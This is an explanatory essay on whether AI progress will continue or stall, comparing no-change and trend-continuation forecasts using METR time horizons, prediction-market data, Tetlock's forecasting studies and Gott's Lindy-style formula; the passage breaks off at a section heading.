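# Should we expect AI progress to continue or to stall? The no-change and trend-continuation defaults

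## What are the two defaults, and why do they clash over AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly in recent years, and people disagree about whether this will continue or stall. A full answer would need a model of everything that drives progress, from the supply of chips and electricity to the rate at which researchers find better methods. Very few people have such a model, but people without one still need some expectation. A student choosing a degree or a ministry drafting a ten-year plan is assuming something about AI, even without having studied it.

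A *default* is what a person expects before looking at evidence about the particular case. Two competing defaults apply to AI. One is that the world will stay much as it is, and the other is that AI capabilities will keep growing at their recent rate. Both extend the past into the future, and neither requires much knowledge of how AI works.

A default can give a precise probability. In the sunrise problem, a person knows nothing about astronomy except that the sun has risen on each of the past N days, and must say how likely it is to rise tomorrow. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace answered (N + 1)/(N + 2), so ten sunrises in a row justify a confidence of 11/12 and a thousand justify 1,001/1,002. The formula uses no physics, and anyone who learns how the Earth rotates can discard it.

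### The "too wild" reaction

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, examined how defaults affect people's reactions to startling predictions. He put the chance of "transformative" AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, at more than 10 percent by 2036 and about 50 percent by 2060. He knew that many readers would find this too wild to accept without extremely good arguments, and he admitted that he had first reacted the same way.

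His explanation is that the listener may be unable to fault the arguments, yet can see a simple and relevant way of looking at the claim that makes it seem very unlikely. If a founder says her startup will be the next Google, her business plan may have no visible flaw, but there are perhaps millions of startups, and almost none of them end up like Google. Similarly, a prediction that college will be obsolete in ten years seems unlikely because college has lasted for hundreds of years.

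The simple view sets a starting probability, which should change only with evidence. It also puts the *burden of proof*, the duty to give evidence for a claim, on whoever departs from the default. The founder should therefore ask what her company has that the other hopefuls lacked.

One claim can have several simple default views, with very different starting probabilities. Karnofsky suggested a 15 to 30 percent chance that this is the most important century in history. A skeptic can reply that if humanity's future is about as long as its past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in total, so the chance for any one of them is at most 1 in 1,000. On that view Karnofsky's figure is at least 150 times too high. But an Open Philanthropy report that he summarizes adapted the sunrise problem, replacing the record of past sunrises with the record of failure to build advanced AI. That record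 was only 65 years long, because people had been trying only since 1956. The report's best guess for AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work was 8 percent by 2036 and 13 percent by 2060. Karnofsky's numbers are higher, but less than four times as high.

### Projecting a level and projecting a rate

A *no-change forecast* is the prediction that a quantity will stay at its present level, or that an unusual event will not happen. A *trend forecast* is the prediction that a quantity will keep changing at its recent rate. For something that grows exponentially, multiplying by the same factor in each equal stretch of time, the handiest way to state the rate is the *doubling time*, D. If the quantity stands at h0 on the date t0, the trend forecast for a later date t is

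h(t) = h0 × 2^((t − t0)/D)

After one doubling time the exponent is 1 and the quantity has doubled; after two it has quadrupled. The no-change forecast, h(t) = h0, holds the level constant, whereas the trend forecast holds the doubling time constant.

Exponential growth is hard to judge by eye on an ordinary chart, where the curve shoots upward and the early years look flat. Taking logarithms to base 2 of both sides of the formula gives

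log h(t) = log h0 + (t − t0)/D

which is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/D. On a chart with a logarithmic axis the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from two to four, or from eight to sixteen, so a quantity that doubles every seven months climbs the same distance every seven months. When people say that an exponential "has not bent", they mean that new points still fall near that line.

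People who expect a stall usually picture a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first and then levels off. The share of households with a refrigerator has to follow something like this curve because it cannot pass 100 percent. The *inflection point* is where the curve stops steepening and begins to flatten, which happens at half the final ceiling in the standard version, the logistic curve. The logistic curve's proportional growth rate falls in step with the room that remains, so a quantity at 1 percent of the ceiling still grows at 99 percent of its initial rate, one at 10 percent grows at 90 percent, and one at the inflection point grows at half. With only noisy measurements of the early stretch, it is hard to tell a sigmoid from a true exponential. A trend forecaster can therefore accept that a ceiling exists and still expect growth to continue through the period in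 question.

### How researchers measure AI capability

Forecasting a trend requires a quantity to measure, and "capability" has no natural unit. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, nearly all in software and machine learning. One of the shortest, picking a shell script from a list of four files, takes a person three seconds. Another, speeding up a program that simulates financial trades, takes eight hours. The researchers timed professionals with about five years' experience on average, in more than 800 attempts, and used the average time of the successful attempts as the length of each task. They estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no timings.

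They then ran each AI model about eight times on each task, scored every run as a success or a failure, and fitted a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

p = σ((log h − log t) × β)

Here σ is the logistic function, the same S-shape as before, but plotted against task length instead of time. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is one half. So h is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the AI system has a 50% chance of completing. METR calls it the *time horizon*.

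A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model is dependable on two-hour tasks, since horizons at an 80 percent success rate were four to six times shorter.

The horizons lay close to a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic axis against the models' release dates. They rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, nearly twelve doublings. Across the whole period, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. METR also considered whether a sigmoid would fit the points better. On its page of running measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that it has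 seen no slowdown, and that small changes in the data can greatly change the ceiling of a sigmoid fitted only to its early part.

The slope of this line is better established than its height. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error in the timings as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A trend forecaster can tolerate this, because an error in the starting level changes when a given horizon arrives but not the pace of growth. Even a tenfold error would shift that date by only 3.3 doublings, or about two years.

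In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Equal steps up METR's chart are not always equal steps in difficulty, so a straight stretch of the line may include both easy and hard gains.

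The other measure in wide use sets human time aside. Researchers usually score AI models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, but a benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. The research group Epoch AI built the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) to get around this by merging many benchmarks into one score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They give each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D (unrelated to the doubling time), and assume that

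score(m, b) = σ(α × (C − D))

where α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark climb. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Since many models have taken several of the same tests, the overlaps fix all the numbers together, much as chess ratings can rank players who have never met. Each benchmark's scores trace a sigmoid and flatten near 100 percent, while C has no maximum. A flat line on an old benchmark is thus no sign that capability has stopped growing.

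Epoch AI sets the units of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. At the index's launch, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. Adding points on the ECI is therefore like multiplying the time horizon, and a trend forecast for the ECI adds a fixed number of points per year. The index's weakness is its assumption that a single number can represent capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this works imperfectly, since Claude models did better than their overall score implied on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Developers can also tune models to popular tests, which inflates their scores.

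### A worked example

In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour. METR originally estimated 56 minutes, and METR (2026) revised this to 60 after expanding its test set to 228 tasks. We can forecast the horizon for March 2026 by setting h0 to one hour and D to seven months.

The no-change forecast is one hour. The trend forecast is 3.3 hours, because twelve months is 12/7, or about 1.71, doubling times, and 2^1.71 is about 3.3. Using the two ends of the confidence interval for the doubling time gives a range of 2.9 to 4.6 hours, all well above one hour. The gap widens with time, and by March 2028 the no-change forecast is still one hour while the trend forecast is about 35 hours.

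Forecasters who know the field often start from the trend figure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting the longest horizon METR would measure by the end of 2026. She worked out what the long-run trend implied, then raised it by more than a fifth for her median guess, because recent growth might have been faster.

### One history, two readings

The world as a whole has a long record of gradual change. Its economy has grown by a few percent a year for more than two centuries, and no invention in that time has transformed it within a few years. Karnofsky summarized the resulting objection to his own forecast as "the world simply doesn't change that fast." He thought this view was reasonable, and it made him especially skeptical of predictions that transformative AI would arrive by 2036. METR's chart, however, shows six years of points along a straight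 line.

The two defaults conflict when the trend is extended far enough. Kwa and colleagues extended it to a horizon of one working month (167 hours) and got a central date of mid-2029. This matches the formula, since going from one hour to 167 takes 7.4 doublings, or a little over four years at seven months each. Kwa and colleagues warned that real forecasts will have larger errors than this naive extrapolation, but they also could not rule out that such a system would transform society. So someone who assumes only that the doubling time will stay the same predicts something close to what the no-change forecaster considers almost impossible. The no-change forecaster thinks the trend forecaster is making the bold claim by predicting an unprecedented upheaval, while the trend forecaster thinks the bold claim is to expect a stall when there is no sign of the trend bending.

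A person can hold both defaults for a while, because they concern different things. The length of the tasks that models can complete could keep doubling while offices change slowly, since METR's tasks are tidy and automatically scored, and Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier ones. The two defaults are harder to reconcile as the tasks get longer, because a model that can finish a month-long project is doing much of what employers pay people for. The same study also found that performance on the messier tasks was improving at a similar rate to performance on the tidy ones.

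METR has kept measuring, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on the public models of November 2026. But the chart alone cannot settle which reading deserves more trust, because a lasting exponential and the early part of a sigmoid would both produce a line that has held so far. The essayist Scott Alexander defends the trend with Lindy's law, the rule that something of unknown lifespan should last about as long again as it has lasted so far. Others hold that anyone who predicts a transformed world must supply the proof.

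## When is "nothing ever happens" a sound rule, and when is it a bias?

"Nothing ever happens" is a popular slogan for the no-change default. Know Your Meme's *Nothing Ever Happens* dates it to July 2014 or earlier on /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan, where one user was complaining that the world had become boring. Others began using the phrase to reply to "It's Happening", the board's meme for each new crisis. In April 2024, after Iran's defense minister announced an attack on Israel, a version spread in which a cartoon character bets everything on nothing happening, according to Know Your Meme's *All In on Nothing Happens*.

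Traders on prediction markets make this bet with real money. A "Yes" contract pays one dollar if a stated outcome occurs and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents implies a chance of roughly 30 percent. The matching "No" contract, which pays if the outcome does not occur, costs about 70 cents. In April 2026 the artist and programmer Sterling Crispin released Nothing Ever Happens, a trading bot that buys only "No" on the large prediction market Polymarket. His reason was that about three-quarters of its markets resolve to "No". Protos, in *This bot only bets 'No' on Polymarket*, checked this against Polymarket's accuracy page, which gave 73.3 percent "No" and 26.7 percent "Yes".

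### Do market prices already allow for the rule?

The 73.3 percent figure overstates how often the world stays the same, because Polymarket splits some events into several markets. For the 2024 US presidential election, it ran separate markets on Donald Trump, Kamala Harris and other candidates. All but one had to resolve "No" whoever won, and the single "Yes" marked a change of party in the White House. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) reports an average of 4.1 markets per political event on Polymarket, and as many as 144 for one sports event.

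A high share of "No" outcomes also isn't enough to make a profit. If "No" wins 73.3 percent of the time, a buyer who pays 75 cents for it loses 1.7 cents on average. Crispin acknowledged that the bot had to buy below 73 cents, and he capped its price at 65, but it has lost money. When "No" is that cheap, traders usually have some reason to think the event is more likely than most, so the overall average no longer applies.

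As a betting rule, "nothing ever happens" is sound if traders overpay for "Yes", and on the whole they do, slightly. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) studied 41.6 million trades on Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange. In markets about a single company or person, traders who accepted an offer already on the site bought "Yes" 60.2 percent of the time. Weighted by trades, only 30.9 percent of those markets settled "Yes", and "Yes" prices were too high across the whole range of probabilities. The people on the other side of these trades earned an average of 1.91 cents per one-dollar contract, compared with 0.82 cents in markets on broad quantities such as inflation and stock indexes.

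Buyers overpay most for unlikely events. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) examined 46,282 Kalshi contracts and found that prices predicted outcomes well overall, but that buyers of contracts under 10 cents lost more than 60 percent of their money. This bias showed signs of shrinking. On Polymarket, the result depends on how markets are counted. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that contracts under 10 cents lost 6.3 percent when they weighted every market equally, but gained 4.1 percent when they first grouped related markets into events.

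Traders seem to expect too much change when a question is new and then correct themselves. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) compares markets about people's own goals with ordinary ones. Ordinary markets priced at 50 percent in their first week resolved "Yes" 41 to 43 percent of the time, while those priced at 50 percent a day before closing resolved "Yes" 50 percent of the time.

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) reports that political prices on Kalshi and Polymarket are too close to 50 percent, which means traders underrate likely changes as well as overrating unlikely ones. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket* covers 7,661 markets and reports that those priced at around 70 percent resolved "Yes" 96.5 percent of the time, though there were only 29 such markets.

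"Nothing ever happens" is useful advice for someone reacting to a headline, and on a new or far-fetched question it justifies lowering the estimated probability of the event by several percentage points. Someone who starts from a market price should lower it much less, because traders have already made most of that adjustment.

### Tetlock's experts against simple rules

The best-known evidence for the rule comes from politics. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts from people who studied or commented on politics and economics for a living. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) gives the total as about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. People often quote 82,000 instead, probably because that figure counts each prediction's three probabilities separately.

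In Tetlock's study, as Collins describes it in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, each question had three possible outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them. A question might be whether a government would lose strength, keep its position or gain strength at the next election, or whether economic growth would be below 1.75 percent, between 1.75 and 3.25 percent, or higher. Tetlock then scored the answers on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is high when events given a 10 percent chance happen about 10 percent of the time. Discrimination is high when a forecaster gives high probabilities to what happens and low ones to what doesn't. Someone who answers every question with the long-run average can be perfectly calibrated and still discriminate poorly.

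The experts, who averaged 12 years in their fields, did much better than Berkeley undergraduates but only slightly better than a "chimp" that gave each outcome one chance in three. Simple formulas that projected the recent past forward beat the experts, and more elaborate statistical models beat them by a wide margin. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, notes that even simple extrapolations of each case's own trend did better than every group of human forecasters.

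Retellings often exaggerate how badly the experts did. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues write that the 2005 study found experts had trouble beating extrapolation on leadership changes, policy changes and economic indicators, and that specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields. They add that it did not show experts to be no better than dart-throwing chimps. The study's design may also have made the experts look worse than they were. Collins cites the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that the questions were hard and the choice of answers narrow, which favored random guessing. The experts also had nothing at stake when they filled in the survey.

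The simple rules that beat the experts in the study included both no-change and trend forecasts, although people cite it in support of "nothing ever happens". Predicting that a government will keep its position is a no-change forecast. Predicting that growth will stay between 1.75 and 3.25 percent is a trend forecast for the size of the economy, because it implies that the economy will get larger every year. The study therefore supports simple defaults over expert forecasts, but it doesn't favor one default over the other. Its forecasts covered only politics and economics, and most looked no more than five years ahead.

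In a later tournament, run by a US intelligence agency from 2011 to 2015, teams forecast hundreds of geopolitical questions. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won, and its best 2 percent of forecasters each year became known as *superforecasters*. Some participants had an hour of training and later labeled which of its principles they were using. Kokotajlo reports that only one principle, comparing the case with similar past cases, was significantly correlated with better forecasts. Tetlock advises starting from that comparison as a default and then adjusting for the details of the case.

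### Right 99 percent of the time

Starting from a default is different from never leaving it. In *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022), Alexander imagines a security guard who ignores every noise because he assumes it is the wind, and a futurist who dismisses every prediction of upheaval. Both are right 99.9 percent of the time. Alexander objects that a rock with "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it would do the guard's job equally well.

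If an event has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, a person who predicts every January that it won't happen will be right 99 times in a typical century. But a listener who already knows the 1 percent figure learns nothing from the prediction, because it is the same every year, including the year the event happens.

Suppose that warning signs appear in five years of the century and that the event happens in one of those five. The table compares three forecasters. The first always says 0 percent, the second always says 1 percent, and the third says 20 percent when the signs appear and 0.01 percent when they don't.

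| Forecaster | Years on the right side of 50% | Total squared error (lower is better) | Total logarithmic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 99 | 1.00 | minus infinity |
| Always 1% | 99 | 0.99 | −5.60 |
| 20% when signs appear, otherwise 0.01% | 99 | 0.80 | −2.51 |

All three forecasters have the same record if we only count the years in which they leaned the right way. The one who watches for signs even looks worse to a casual observer because of the four false alarms. The widely used Brier score is based on squared error, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Squared error gives the sign-watcher a better score, but it barely distinguishes a forecast of 0 percent from one of 1 percent.

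The logarithmic score does separate them. Each year's score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If the event occurs, a forecast of 1 percent scores −4.6 and a forecast of 0.01 percent scores −9.2. A forecast of zero scores minus infinity, so no number of quiet years can make up for a single event that the forecaster called impossible.

This helps settle a dispute about Alexander's futurist, who ends up with the best score. *Rock is Strong*, Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to the essay, objects that some upheavals do occur, and that a forecaster who gave them all probabilities near zero would then lose all his points. Mowshowitz is right under the logarithmic score, but Alexander is closer to the truth under the Brier score. There a forecaster can lose at most 1 point on a single miss, so a stubborn skeptic can rank near the top for decades.

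Mowshowitz also doubts that "nothing ever changes" is precise enough to bet on. Dictatorship in the United States would be a change from the status quo, but some country becoming a dictatorship within ten years might not be. He still thinks a superforecaster should keep the rock on the desk as a reminder not to get carried away. He also notes that a human guard, unlike a rock, will get up when he hears things being smashed.

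Alexander also worries that experts quietly copy the rule. He imagines an island with a volcano that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. The queen punishes honest volcanologists for their occasional false alarms and promotes those who always say that the volcano is not erupting. After 500 years only the latter are left, and when the volcano erupts nobody has warned the islanders. Listening to such experts makes people overconfident. Someone who starts out 99.9 percent sure that the volcano won't erupt might become 99.99 or 99.999 percent sure after hearing several of them agree, although they are only repeating a rule the listener already knew.

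The rule also weakens as the question gets wider. Tetlock and colleagues give the formula for an event with the same independent chance f in each of T years:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

A 1 percent yearly chance becomes 63.4 percent over a century. The chance that Alexander's volcano erupts within 500 years is 39 percent. People who use 1 percent for the whole century make a large error while feeling cautious. Bundling many events together has the same effect as waiting longer. If ten independent events each have a 5 percent chance, the chance that none happens is only 60 percent. Polymarket sells such bundles under the name "Nothing Ever Happens". The 2026 edition included a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and an American acquisition of Greenland, and traders at one point priced "nothing" at 56 percent. Two other editions have already ended with a listed event happening.

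### Why people miss real changes

Disaster researchers described the harmful form of the rule long before the meme. The sociologist Thomas Drabek interviewed families who had been ordered to evacuate during a 1965 flood in Denver. They typically did not believe the order at first, and many checked with other people before acting. In *The Continuity Principle* (1994), the psychologists Haim Omer and Nahman Alon used the term *normalcy bias* for the tendency to underestimate how likely or severe a disruption will be. They paired it with an opposite error, "abnormalcy bias", which is underestimating how well people will cope once disaster strikes.

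Most days bring no flood, and many warnings come to nothing, so a household with no other information should put the risk low. It is a mistake to keep the same estimate after an order to evacuate.

People also project exponential growth badly, even when they accept that something is growing. For *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the start of a series and asked them to extend it by intuition. A series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 grows about 2.7-fold at each step, so it passes 20,000 five steps later. In tasks of this kind, it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not improve the answers.

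Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast got a more hopeful result in the United States in late March 2020. Many of their participants thought coronavirus cases were growing linearly, and correcting this misperception increased support for social distancing.

These experiments show that people are bad at extending an exponential in their heads. They do not show that real quantities keep growing exponentially, because the 1975 experimenters chose the series and could define the right answer. The finding is a reason to calculate the trend forecast for AI instead of guessing it, but it is not evidence about whether the trend will last.

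### COVID-19 as a test of both defaults

People who expected no change were wrong about the COVID-19 pandemic, and a few weeks later so were people who expected the trend to continue. Zucker (2026), in *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, collects examples of the first mistake. On January 31, 2020, the news site Vox asked on Twitter whether this would be a deadly pandemic and answered "No". On February 1, the *Washington Post* ran a headline calling flu a much bigger threat "for now". Zucker also recalls Alexander's parody of the reasoning, that there was no reason to panic because the country had only ten cases.

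The United States had about ten confirmed COVID-19 cases at the start of February 2020 and about 200,000 at the start of April, which means cases doubled about every four days. A forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of about 20,000. Part of the growth came from wider testing, but deaths also rose steeply. Anyone who had extrapolated from the early spread abroad would have done far better.

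If the same person had kept extending the line in April, doubling every four days from 200,000, they would have forecast about 36 million cases by the end of the month. The actual count was about one million, so the trend forecast would have been wrong by a factor of 36 and a no-change forecast of 200,000 by a factor of 5. Official planning overshot too. On March 24, with New York's cases doubling about every three days, Governor Andrew Cuomo said the state might need 140,000 hospital beds. The number of patients in hospital peaked below 19,000 in April.

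The overshoot does not show that extrapolating was foolish in March. People stayed at home and governments closed schools and businesses, partly because the projections frightened them, and that slowed the virus. Unlike a forecast of an eruption, a forecast of an epidemic can change its own outcome. But anyone still projecting four-day doublings in late April was ignoring several weeks of data in which daily new cases had stopped climbing.

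The reporter Kelsey Piper, also of Vox, handled February better than most. A week after her employer's tweet, she wrote that it was too early to reassure anyone, because so much about the virus was unknown and the death toll might reach the tens of thousands. That was far below the millions who eventually died, but much closer than the tweet's "no". Piper later said that she had privately told her family to prepare for quarantine and had expressed less worry in print than she felt, to avoid sounding alarmist or getting ahead of health officials. Zucker sees a general incentive to do this, because someone who sounds the alarm early loses some credibility at once, while the harm from a missed disaster comes later and falls on everyone. The published consensus can therefore lean toward "nothing ever happens" even when individual experts have doubts.

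### Does the probability move?

The same words can express a sound rule or a bias, and what separates them is whether the person's probability moves when evidence of change arrives. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which it should move:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if the change is coming ÷ chance of seeing it if not)

Suppose someone gives a change a 1 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 99, and then sees a warning sign that is 20 times as likely if the change is coming as if it isn't. The odds should rise to 20 to 99, or about 17 percent. That person should still expect no change and will probably be right, so an observer can't tell from the answer "probably not" whether someone is biased. Someone who stays at 1 percent after seeing the sign has the bias, while someone who jumps to 90 percent has overreacted.

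Tetlock measured this kind of updating in experts, whom he sorted on a scale from "hedgehogs", who explain everything by one big idea, to "foxes", who combine many small ones. Collins reports that when events surprised them, foxes shifted their beliefs by about 59 percent of the amount that Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs by 19 percent. In some exercises, hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction. At those rates, a fox in the example above would move from 1 percent to about 10 percent, and a hedgehog to about 4 percent. Foxes also forecast more accurately.

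The test only works on people who give a probability. Zucker criticizes the habit of answering every question with "we just don't know", which can look like humility but leaves no estimate to revise. The test also works better if people say in advance what would count as evidence, since surprises are easy to explain away afterward. Tetlock's experts often did this by insisting that they had nearly been right.

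Trend forecasters have to pass the same test. Someone who expects AI to stall can write down, before METR publishes its next measurements, how long a time horizon would change their mind and by how much. Someone who expects the doubling to continue can do the same for a run of new models that fail to beat the old ones.

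## What grounds are there for expecting a trend to continue?

A forecaster who promises to revise a forecast as evidence arrives needs a starting probability. Someone who expects AI to keep improving at its recent rate needs the probability that this growth will end within some period, such as the next two years. The trend formula doesn't provide it, because the formula assumes that the doubling time never changes.

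### Alexander's argument from ignorance

Alexander offered a way to find the number in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in May 2026. He was answering people who dismiss projections of AI progress by saying that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. He agrees that they do, since nothing can grow forever, but points out that this doesn't establish when. It would be true whether AI progress leveled off next month or in 2060. He uses projections of solar power, birth rates and AI time horizons to illustrate that people have often predicted a flattening far too early.

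The best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it. Someone who knows how quickly a virus spreads and how many people are still susceptible can estimate when an epidemic will peak. AI forecasters have some of this knowledge, such as what data centers cost and how they work. But they don't know how long researchers will keep finding ways around shortages of training data, or why models improve so regularly as developers add computing power.

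Alexander recommends Lindy's law to anyone who knows none of this, or who distrusts the people who claim to. He dates the start of AI's rapid improvement to 2019, seven years before he wrote, so a person using the law should expect about seven more years of it, with a 22 percent chance that it ends within two. Those who are sure it will end sooner can present a model of AI progress and explain where other people's models went wrong. If they have no model, he asks why they aren't using Lindy's law.

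The law is named after a New York delicatessen, the setting of a 1964 anecdote about predicting how long a comedian's career will last (Toby Ord, *The Lindy Effect*, 2023). The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot adopted the name in 1982 for a rule about the length of a person's collected works.

### Where the 22 percent comes from

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the formula behind Alexander's figure in *Nature* in 1993. He had first used the idea in 1969, on a visit to the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He had no reason to think he had come at a special point in the Wall's history, so he gave himself a 50 percent chance of being in the middle half of it. In that case, between a quarter and three-quarters of the Wall's life was over, and it would stand for another two years and eight months to 24 years. The Wall fell 20 years later, which, according to Ord, prompted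 Gott to publish.

The same reasoning gives a probability for any length of time. Let t be the age of a trend and T its total lifespan, which nobody knows yet. If the present is a random moment in the trend's life, the fraction t/T is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The trend will last at least Y more years if T is at least t + Y, which means that t/T is at most t/(t + Y). The chance that a number drawn evenly from between 0 and 1 falls below some point is equal to that point, so

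P(at least Y more years) = t/(t + Y)

If a trend has lasted seven years (t = 7), the chance that it lasts at least two more is 7/9, or 78 percent. The chance that it lasts at least seven more is 7/14, or 50 percent, so its median remaining life is seven years. METR's original projection had AI reaching a time horizon of one working month in mid-2029, three years after Alexander wrote. The formula gives a 70 percent chance that the trend lasts that long.

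Alexander illustrates the idea with two geysers. A passer-by who knows nothing about geysers learns from signs that one last erupted 10 minutes ago and the other 100,000 years ago. The formula gives the first geyser an 86 percent chance of erupting within the next hour, and the second about one chance in 880 million.

The answer for AI depends heavily on when the trend began. The table applies the formula as of mid-2026 to four possible starting dates.

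| Trend begins | Age in years | Chance it ends within two years | Median remaining life | Chance it lasts until mid-2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956, when researchers founded the field | 70 | 3% | 70 years | 96% |
| 2012, when deep neural networks took the lead in image recognition | 14 | 12.5% | 14 years | 82% |
| 2019, when developers began scaling up language models | 7 | 22% | 7 years | 70% |
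| Early 2024, when growth became faster | 2.5 | 44% | 2.5 years | 45% |

These dates belong to different trends. Someone who counts from 1956 is predicting that AI will keep improving at its long-run average pace, slow decades included, while someone who counts from 2024 is predicting that the fastest growth so far will continue. If that growth ends, AI may return to its earlier pace, so 44 percent is not the chance of a stall. Even the 22 percent partly covers the chance of a speed-up, because Alexander applies the law to the time before a trend "changes shape", and a trend that speeds up also changes shape.

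### How good is the formula's record?

Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, describes several tests of predicting how much longer something will last from its current age. On the day his *Nature* article appeared, he looked up the 44 plays and musicals running on and off Broadway and predicted, with 95 percent confidence, that each would run for another 1/39 to 39 times its current age. By 2016, according to Ord, 42 of the shows had closed, all within these limits. About 94 percent of the reigns of the 313 heads of state and government in power on the same day also fell within these limits.

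This success is weaker than it sounds, because the upper limit of the 95 percent range is 1,521 times the lower limit. The range for how much longer a seven-year-old AI trend will last runs from nine weeks to 273 years. The physicist Carlton Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, points out that anyone could write down an equally wide range without analysis and do just as well. He recommends looking at the probability the formula gives to things lasting a very long time. *Nature* was 123 years old in 1993, and the formula gives it a one in 20 chance of publishing for more than another 2,337 years.

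In 1996 Gott predicted with 95 percent confidence that the Chicago White Sox, who had last won the World Series in 1917, would win it again between 1999 and 5077. They won in 2005, and Gott counts this as a success. But Caves (2008) calculated that Gott's formula had given them only a 10 percent chance of winning by then. Assuming that all the major-league teams were equally likely to win each year gives 26 percent, so a crude model did better than the formula by using a little knowledge of baseball.

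### Caves's objection to the derivation

Caves also thinks that Gott's derivation is wrong. About half of the dogs alive today are in the first half of their lives, so a dog of unknown age has an even chance of being in the first half of its own. It doesn't follow that a 12-year-old dog has an even chance of reaching 24. Once an observer learns the age, the prediction has to come from what the observer already believed about how long such things last. Let S(T) be the probability, before anyone looks, of a total life of at least T years. Learning that the thing has reached age t rules out shorter lives and does nothing else, so

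P(at least Y more years) = S(t + Y)/S(t)

This matches Gott's formula at every age only if S(T) is proportional to 1/T. Statisticians call such a belief scale-free, because someone who holds it has no idea whether the thing typically lasts minutes or centuries.

The formula fails badly where a natural time scale exists. In one of Caves's examples, a prisoner knows that poison gas will fill the room when a timer reaches 30 minutes, and wakes to find it at 20. The formula gives a two-thirds chance that the gas is at least 10 minutes away, but the prisoner knows it is exactly 10 minutes away. For a stranger celebrating a fiftieth birthday, the formula gives an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150.

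Caves proposed a bet to Gott based on this objection. In 1999 he asked people in his university department for the ages of their dogs and got a list of 24. For each of the six dogs older than ten, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 at two-to-one odds that the dog would not live to twice its age. By Gott's formula, Gott would gain an average of $500 per bet, but Gott declined. All six dogs had died by 2008, and Caves reports that he would have won every bet.

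Gott answers that his formula applies to a dog picked at random, or to all 24 together, and that the six oldest are special by definition. Caves agrees that it works for a random dog, but objects that Gott applies it to particular things whose ages he knows. Caves has the stronger argument on this point. Someone asking about AI is also asking about one trend of known age, and can't average over a random sample.

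Caves and Gott agree on more than their dispute suggests. Caves writes that Gott's rule is "your best bet" when no time scale is identifiable, and Gott accepts that real data can narrow a forecast. When Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, Gott's formula gave him between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. Gott narrowed this to between 72 and 4,295 days using the record of earlier presidents, and to between 226 and 2,796 by adding the constitutional limit of two terms. Clinton left 2,795 days later. Alexander's argument therefore holds only for someone who has no defensible time scale for AI progress.

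### A second route to the same formula

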